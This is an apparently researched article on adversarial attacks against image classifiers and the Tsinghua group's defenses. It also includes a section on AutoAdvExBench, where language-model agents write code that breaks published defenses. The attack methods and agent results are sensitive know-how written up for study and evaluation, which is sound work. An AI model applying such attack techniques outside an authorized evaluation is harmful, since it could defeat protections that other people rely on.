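For ADP, the search did not meaningfully improve on AutoAttack. AutoAttack had reached 4.1%, and three separate runs of the search gave between 3.9% and 4.2%. The model combined ADP with JPEG compression, random rotation and a layer that distorts the scores, and the search removed all three additions.

In a more informative experiment on the same model, Yao and colleagues ran four common attacks with the default settings of the attacks' software libraries. The strongest, PGD, left 35.0% accuracy. When the system tuned the settings of those four attacks, accuracy fell to 17.3%, the largest improvement in attack strength among the nine models compared. Across the models, the tuned attacks typically took more steps and larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues had made the same correction to the ADP evaluation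 by hand.

Neither MI nor the MMC loss was among the 24 models, but the search space probably contains an attack on each. One objective in that space raises the logit of a chosen target class, which for the MMC network means moving the features towards that class's center. For MI, the system would only need to run a gradient attack through the whole defense.

The results also help show whether the warnings about the six robust models were justified. The warning was justified for the model that can reject images, which fell from 77.6% to 26.9%. But for two others, the results of the search and AutoAttack differed by no more than 0.02 points. Either unconstrained failure gives false alarms for adversarially trained models, or the search and AutoAttack miss the same examples.

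The system did worse than human experts against some defenses. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the 2019 detector to 0% with a custom blend of two images, a method missing from the search space. Breaking the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network required a slow attack that estimates gradients from thousands of queries. At up to 30 seconds per image, the attack took 38 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the search. When Yao and colleagues removed that attack from the search space and tested the defense at 8/255, the system found a substitute that left 2.3% accuracy, close to the 0.16% that human attackers had reached.

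Yao and colleagues claimed to automate only part of the work. Their system recombines known methods, and people still have to invent new ones and add them to the search space.

### Language-model agents

A language model can write attack code that nobody has put in a search space. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can also break published defenses. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the five researchers who created the benchmark, had both signed the 2020 statement about automation.

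The researchers started with more than 600,000 research papers, used automatic filters and manual selection to find 211 suitable defenses with public code, and tried to run them. Most still did not work after several hours of effort. The code from 46 papers did work, giving 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 simplified defenses from an online course.

The agent gets a defense's source code, a working version of its prediction step, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It may also get the paper, though this did not help in early tests. It can write and run programs, read the results and revise its attack. It must return 1,000 altered images within the limit, and it succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. A computer can check this, so no one has to judge the agent's reasoning.

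General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses at first. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages and counted for how many of the 51 published defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, completed each stage.

| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
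| Carry out a many-step attack (PGD) | 11 |

The model failed on 20 defenses before it got as far as testing their robustness. It broke 11 of the published defenses, or 21%. It also broke 13 of the 24 simplified course defenses, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. The attempts were cheap by research standards, costing $0.51 to $3.74 per defense depending on the model.

The scores rose within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defenses. Coding agents have since improved greatly, so these scores very likely understate what agents can do in late 2026. By 2026 agents had also begun to develop white-box attacks on language models that outperformed the published attacks they started from.

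A perfect score may be impossible because the benchmark includes models trained with several forms of adversarial training, and some of them may be robust enough that no attack can halve their accuracy.

### The Tsinghua defenses in the benchmark

The benchmark includes MI and the MMC loss but not ADP. Agents broke all three of its MI implementations, reducing accuracy from 93.4% to 1.9% on one and from 90.0% to 32.5% on another.

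The 1.9% is far below the 43.9% that Tramèr and colleagues measured for MI on an adversarially trained network, probably because this implementation used a network trained only with mixup, a combination the 2020 study did not test. If so, the result confirms that MI adds little to such a network. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, and that success in the benchmark doesn't count as a definitive break.

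No agent in the first tests produced a working attack on the MMC network, although the successful attack on it is among the simplest in the 2020 study. Outdated software may be the reason. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A failure of this kind is not evidence that a defense is robust.

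The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 study. In the first tests, agents broke two of them, MI and k-winners-take-all. Attacks on both had already been published, so the models may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because even giving a model the attack paper did not noticeably raise its success rate.

The 2020 statement no longer holds in its broad form. Programs can tune an attack to a particular defense, and agents can read unfamiliar code and write an attack for it, though in 2025 they still failed on most published defenses. The narrower claim has held up better, since no fixed attack has worked against every defense. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, which of the two Auto-PGD objectives was stronger depended on the defense. Defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy under cross-entropy and none under the difference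 of logits ratio, while the 2019 detector kept 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under the difference of logits ratio.

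## The Tsinghua group's work after 2020

After 2020 the Tsinghua group mostly stopped proposing replacements for adversarial training and tried to improve it instead. It also began to report accuracy under AutoAttack and, for its next detector, to attack the classifier and the detector together. In its papers, the group gives reasons for these changes other than the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, which became public in February 2020. The group's own benchmark had pointed towards adversarial training two months earlier.

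### The group's own benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (December 2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Six of the seven authors, including Pang and Zhu, were at Tsinghua, and the seventh was at RealAI. They objected to comparing defenses at a single perturbation budget, and instead plotted accuracy against the budget and against the number of attack steps or queries. The curves for two defenses can cross. For example, TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image, had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15.

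One of the tested defenses was the group's own ADP ensemble. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Undefended network | ADP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | weights | 21.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM | weights | 0.0% | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| SPSA | class scores | 0.0% | 9.7% | 61.1% |
| NAttack | class scores | 0.0% | 2.4% | 48.6% |
| BIM on another network, then transferred | none | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.2% |

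NAttack uses no gradients. It learns a distribution of altered images around the original from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial. It was more effective against ADP than BIM, which had access to the weights, a classic sign of gradient masking. With NAttack, the median change needed to fool ADP was 0.005, so accuracy at ε = 0.01 was below 50%. That bound is close to the accuracy of about 48% that the ADP paper had reported at the same ε, but at 8/255 ADP had little accuracy left. The transferred examples also fooled ADP about as often as they fooled an undefended network.

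In its discussion of the results, the group concluded that adversarial training with PGD produced the most robust models, and suggested research on preserving clean accuracy and making training more efficient. It did not single out ADP. The group had therefore published the case for its later direction before the attacks on its three defenses appeared.

Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defense in the benchmark, so the attacks were not adaptive in the later sense. They did substitute or average gradients where a defense made them unusable. They did not test mixup inference or the MMC loss. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later criticized the benchmark in *RobustBench* for leaving out some of the best defenses and attacks, and noted that a few of its results were higher than those in the original papers. Members of the group, with researchers from RealAI, Alibaba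 and elsewhere, published another benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

### Feature geometry inside adversarial training

The MMC loss was based on the idea that the arrangement of a network's features affects its robustness. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) kept this idea but dropped the preset centers and used the geometry only to supplement adversarial training. The paper first appeared in February 2020, the same month as the attacks, so the work must have begun before the attacks were published.

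In an ordinary network without a bias term, the score of class j is the product of a weight vector and the features:

Wⱼ · z = ‖Wⱼ‖ ‖z‖ cos θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the angle between the two. Making z longer multiplies every score by the same number and can't change the prediction. An attack that spends part of its effort on the length of z wastes it, much as the untargeted attack on the MMC network could push features outwards without leaving the true class. Hypersphere embedding scales both vectors to length 1, so that the scores are simply the cosines. During training it also subtracts a margin m from the true class's cosine and multiplies all of them by a scale s:

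L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ]

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used s = 15 and m = 0.2. The margin requires the true class to score clearly above the others, and the normalization should give training stronger adversarial examples for the same number of steps. Pang and colleagues tested the effect of normalization on an undefended network, where two steps of PGD left 50.4% accuracy with the usual objective and 33.8% when the attack normalized the features.

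The results for robustness depend heavily on the attack. All the figures below are for large networks with 34 layers at ε = 0.031.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, standard objective | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| PGD, 500 steps, standard objective | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps, adaptive objective | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| PGD, 500 steps, adaptive objective | 51.6% | 52.5% |
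| Attack on internal features | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| FAB | 51.2% | 54.5% |

(The adaptive rows repeat the standard results for the baseline, which has no scale or margin to adapt to.)

The adaptive attack maximizes the training loss, with its scale and margin, instead of cross-entropy on the bare cosines. This change removed about three quarters of the apparent gain at 20 steps. The paper's formula for the gradient of cross-entropy suggests why. The gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes, and each weight is the probability of that class. Suppose the nearest wrong class has a cosine of 0.5 and another has −0.1. On the bare cosines, the nearest class gets e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the weight of the other, so the attack pushes the input towards many classes at once. With the scale s = 15, the ratio is e^9 ≈ 8,100, and the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

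The results of testing each normalization separately fit this explanation. Under the standard 20-step attack, accuracy was 54.5% with only the features normalized, 53.9% with only the weights normalized, and 59.0% with both. Accuracy jumped only when both were normalized, which turns the scores into bounded cosines and should therefore weaken the standard attack.

The black-box tests support the same conclusion. Unlike in the group's test of the MMC loss, SPSA used its own objective, the difference between the true class's score and the highest wrong score. Against this attack, hypersphere embedding improved on ordinary adversarial training by at most 0.4 points at 20, 50 and 80 steps.

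Under AutoAttack, the 34-layer network with hypersphere embedding reached 53.2%, and one with the same depth and twice the width reached 53.7%, the best published result at the time without extra training data. In the group's next paper, networks of the same two sizes without hypersphere embedding reached 52.2% and 53.3%. The training schedules were not identical, but hypersphere embedding seems to add about half a point to one point. On ImageNet, the hypersphere embedding paper reports a gain of more than eight points under 50 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. This was the standard attack, and an adaptive one might well reduce the gain too.

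### How far a single setting moves the result

A difference of half a point can easily arise by accident. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found little agreement among the training settings of 21 published methods. They said they were motivated by other researchers' finding that stopping adversarial training early gave about as much robustness as almost all the proposed improvements to it.

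Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, was the setting that mattered most. Pang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network with each of the three values used in published methods and tested it at ε = 8/255.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
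| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, so nobody tuning a network on ordinary images would notice the problem. Robust accuracy rose by seven points under PGD and nearly six under AutoAttack, a larger gain than many papers claim for a new method.

Differences in weight decay explained a contradiction in the literature, which Pang describes in the slides *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*. Two teams had found TRADES better than ordinary adversarial training, and another had found it worse. The two teams that found it better had each used the same weight decay for both methods, 0.0002 in one case and 0.0005 in the other. The team that found it worse had used 0.0005 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.0002 for TRADES. In Pang's view, none of them was wrong. Changing the weight decay in TRADES raised the accuracy of a larger network under AutoAttack from 50.6%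 to 54.4%, and the retrained models overtook the best published ones.

Other settings had smaller effects. Replacing the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with Adam lowered a smaller network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Stopping the attack early during training, which some methods do to protect clean accuracy, raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%. The measured drop in robust accuracy depended on the test. It was less than one point under ten steps of PGD but almost two under AutoAttack.

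The survey of settings includes the group's own earlier work on adversarial training with the MMC loss, which used a weight decay of 0.0001, the worst of the three values. The cross-entropy control presumably used the same weight decay, so the comparison between the two was fair in that respect. But with untargeted training, the MMC loss had gained only 1.1 points over that control under PGD, and a better weight decay might have gained several times as much without a new loss. The best weight decay could, however, be different for the smaller networks in that experiment.

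Pang and colleagues limit their conclusions to CIFAR-10 and say these may not hold on other datasets. They ask researchers to hold training settings fixed when comparing methods, and do not claim a new defense. Using more PGD steps or a better attack objective does not control for differences in training settings.

### Pang's account of the bottleneck

The same slides give Pang's view of the field in about early 2021; they are undated but advertise a contest for that year's CVPR conference. He asks where research on defenses had converged "after so many efforts", and names adversarial training and certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee. He writes that adversarial training works well in practice and can withstand adaptive attacks to some extent. He calls certified defenses promising but less effective, and adds that the two approaches can be combined.

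He also sees a bottleneck. Improvements since 2018 had been modest, and the strongest recent result had relied on a larger network, more data and a better weight decay. Pang proposes two ways past it:

- Give an adversarially trained model the option to reject an image.
- Purify the image at test time with an additional model or task, so that a passive defense becomes a dynamic one.

Purification has a similar motive to mixup inference, which also tried to make use of the prediction step. Rejection is a clearer change. In another set of slides, which covers work only up to the MMC loss, Pang had presented correct classification and detection as separate strategies, with correct classification optimal but demanding and detection easier but suboptimal. He now wanted both in the same model, and he built such a model in his next paper.

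### Rejecting uncertain images

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from the problem that even the best adversarially trained models had trouble exceeding 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they call far from practical. The paper, a collaboration between Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia, appeared at CVPR 2022.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, and its true confidence is the probability it gives to the correct class. If a network sees an altered image of a cat and outputs 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", its confidence is 0.7 and its true confidence is 0.2. When the confidence is above one half, the prediction is right exactly when the true confidence is also above one half. This is because the two are equal when the prediction is right, and when it is wrong the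 correct class gets at most the remaining probability, which is less than one half.

Computing the true confidence requires the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't have. The rectified rejection module therefore learns to estimate it. A small extra network, which shares most of its layers with the classifier, outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and the product

rectified confidence = confidence × A

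should match the true confidence. In the example, the ideal A is 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29. The main theorem allows for errors. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is still above one half for every correct prediction and below it for every wrong one. For ξ = 0.1, the confidence has to exceed about 0.53.

The weak point is the condition on A, because an attacker can try to disturb A too. Florian Tramèr argued in 2021 that detecting adversarial examples robustly is nearly as hard as classifying them robustly. Pang and colleagues cite this argument and reply that estimating A to within ξ = 0.1 is comparable to a classification task with 2/ξ = 20 classes, which a network can learn fairly well. But this comparison applies to learning A on a given distribution of images. They acknowledge that keeping A accurate at every point within the budget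 amounts to training a certified classifier, so their reply does not really remove Tramèr's objection.

The gap between the ideal and learned versions is large. The next figures are for an 18-layer network attacked with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The threshold rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images, and accuracy is the share of accepted images that the network classifies correctly.

| Basis for rejection | Accuracy |
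|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| Confidence | 57.2% |
| Rectified confidence | 58.4% |
| True confidence (needs the correct label) | 88.8% |

The learned module captures about one point of the 31 or so between ordinary confidence and the ideal.

The testing was a clear advance on the group's earlier detection experiments, in which standard attacks had not targeted ADP's detection score. Pang and colleagues wrote five attack objectives meant to both fool the classifier and raise the rejection score, varied the weights on the two aims, and ran 500 steps with ten restarts. One version targeted each wrong class in turn. The choice of objective changed accuracy by several points. For adversarial training with rejection based on ordinary confidence, accuracy was 56.7% in the comparison for the first objective and 52.2% in the comparison for the multi-targeted version. Rectified rejection outperformed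 this baseline throughout.

Two other results look stronger than they are. In one test, the attack searched for the smallest change that fooled both the classifier and the rejection module. The average ℓ2 change was 3.28, against 0.87 for the classifier alone, but the attack had to push the rejection score above the median for the training images. A real attacker would only need to pass the rejection threshold, which must be much lower because it lets through 95% of correctly classified images. In the other test, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so the 84.3% measures how the rejection module performs against an oblivious attack.

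The paper also reports that only about half of the adversarial images in its experiments met the conditions of the theorem, and the system can't identify which ones do.

### Redefining robust error

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute part of that drop to how the training goal is defined. By then Pang was also working at Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory in Singapore.

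Let p(·|x) be the true probabilities of the labels for image x and q(·|x) the model's. The usual robust error, written with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averages this quantity over all images:

max over x′ near x of KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′) )

It asks the model to give every nearby image x′ the same probabilities as x. The proposed replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares like with like:

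max over x′ near x of KL( p(·|x′) ‖ q(·|x′) )

Suppose that an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and that a slightly blurred version is a cat with probability 0.6. A model that outputs exactly these values is correct, yet its usual error at the blurred image is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. A model that outputs 0.9 for both images has a usual error of zero there. Under SCORE, the correct model has an error of zero.

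Nobody knows p for real images, so a trainer can't compute SCORE. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the divergence with a true distance D, which obeys the triangle inequality:

D(p(·|x′), q(·|x′)) ≤ D(p(·|x′), p(·|x)) + D(p(·|x), q(·|x′))

The first term on the right depends only on the data. After taking the worst case and averaging, we get a constant C from the first term and the usual robust error, measured with D, from the second. Lowering the usual error therefore lowers an upper bound on SCORE. But a matching lower bound implies that once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further raises SCORE again, because the model has become smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example with C ≈ 0.12, this happened at about the predicted point. The paper presents this effect as a possible explanation of why adversarial training overfits.

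In practice the change is small. Plain distances worked poorly, so the researchers trained with squared error, which a second theorem covers. Squared error and one million generated images together took their models to the top ranks of the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

SCORE's new definition of robustness changes only what the network is trained to do. The evaluation still used AutoAttack and still counted any change of label as a failure, so the new definition could not inflate the scores. The high ranking is good evidence that squared error is a useful training loss. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the trade-off, because C is unknown for real images and may be small at the usual budgets.

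### More data instead of denser features

The MMC paper had argued that robust learning needs more data, and that packing features together could substitute for collecting it. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead made more data, using a diffusion model to generate images for adversarial training. Earlier work had already shown that generated images help, so Wang, Pang and colleagues tested whether a better generator would help more. They cite two years of fast progress in diffusion models as their reason for asking. Chao Du, a co-author of ADP and the MMC loss, is also a co-author of this paper, but Jun Zhu is not, so it is the work of former members more than of the Tsinghua group.

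At ε = 8/255, their best networks reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. These results were 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best on RobustBench, and also exceeded those of earlier models that used additional real photographs. For ℓ2 changes of up to 128/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.86%.

The CIFAR-10 figure is 17 points higher than the best result with hypersphere embedding from less than three years earlier. No single idea can account for most of that rise, because network size, training data and training settings all changed in between. The rise still suggests that data did more for robustness than feature geometry had. The first-place ranking dates from February 2023, and the leaderboard has remained open to new entries.

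Croce and colleagues also exclude some defenses from RobustBench: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices during prediction, and models that run an optimization loop for each image. Such features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness. These rules would have excluded mixup inference. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves on the models that qualify and flag results that look unreliable. A RobustBench rank is therefore harder to obtain by accident than the accuracies reported in the three original papers.

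A group in Taiwan has continued in this direction. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features improved adversarial training across several datasets, beyond the benefit of the generated images.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

At Tsinghua, Zhu, Yinpeng Dong and others began to use the diffusion model itself as the classifier with *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and many can do so for a given class. To classify an image, the system adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise assuming each possible class in turn, such as cat or dog. It predicts the class for which the model removes the noise most accurately. Averaging over several noise levels and random draws makes the prediction more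 stable.

This is the one large exception to the turn towards adversarial training. As with mixup inference, random draws and many passes through a large network make a thorough attack difficult and computationally demanding. The RobustBench rule against random predictions also applies here.

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua and RealAI proved that the output of a diffusion classifier can change only by a limited amount when the image changes slightly. They then extended the method to images with added noise, which gave much tighter guarantees. On CIFAR-10, they certified more than 80% of images for ℓ2 changes below 0.25 and more than 70% for changes below 0.5, using a single existing diffusion model and no extra data.

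If the proof and the computation are correct, no attack within the stated distance can push accuracy below these figures, however well it is adapted to the defense. But the 70% is a lower limit, so it can't be compared directly with the 84.86% that Wang and colleagues measured under attack at almost the same distance.

The guarantee covers much smaller changes than the usual ℓ∞ tests. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

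(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74,

more than three times the certified 0.5. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 protects against every change of up to about 2.3/255 per value. Within that limit it settles the matter in a way that none of the group's earlier experiments could.

### What the authors have said about the attacks

Although most of the developers contacted for the 2020 study confirmed privately that the attacks worked, the Tsinghua authors have said little in public.

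A passage on label smoothing in *Bag of Tricks* comes closest to acknowledging the attacks. Pang and colleagues recall that ADP reduced transfer between the ensemble's members by imposing label smoothing on their average prediction. They then say that, unfortunately, label smoothing with standard training can't stop adaptive attacks, and cite Tramèr and colleagues, but they don't mention that one of those attacks had cut ADP's accuracy to zero. They do describe ADP by its entropy term, which had produced most of the gain in the original experiments. An appendix lists mixup inference among defenses that act at prediction time, without mentioning the attack on it.

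The rectified rejection paper cites the 2020 study in its opening paragraph as evidence that adaptive attacks can evade most defenses, but does not mention that three of the defenses broken in that study were the group's own. The hypersphere embedding paper makes a similar remark but supports it with the studies of 2017 and 2018, and does not cite the 2020 study. The group almost certainly knew of the attacks by the time of the final version, which cites AutoAttack and a paper from October 2020. Pang, Kun Xu and Zhu, who had written the mixup inference paper, were all among its authors. The paper on redefining robust error does not mention the attacks in its introduction.

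None of these papers cites the 2020 study as a reason for changing course. The reasons they give are benchmark results, stalled progress, the loss of clean accuracy and better image generators. The attacks may have influenced the choice of projects and the more careful testing, but the only evidence is that these came later, and the December 2019 benchmark weakens that evidence because it predates the study.

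Pang's slides from about 2021 still present ADP and the MMC loss, with the original MMC results under the heading "White-box Robustness (Adaptive Attacks)". The text of the slides does not mention that stronger adaptive attacks had since reduced those results to almost nothing, and it omits mixup inference. Pang's GitHub profile later listed him at Sea AI Lab and still displayed the code for ADP and the MMC loss among his selected projects. The one-line project descriptions name the conferences where the papers appeared but do not mention the attacks.
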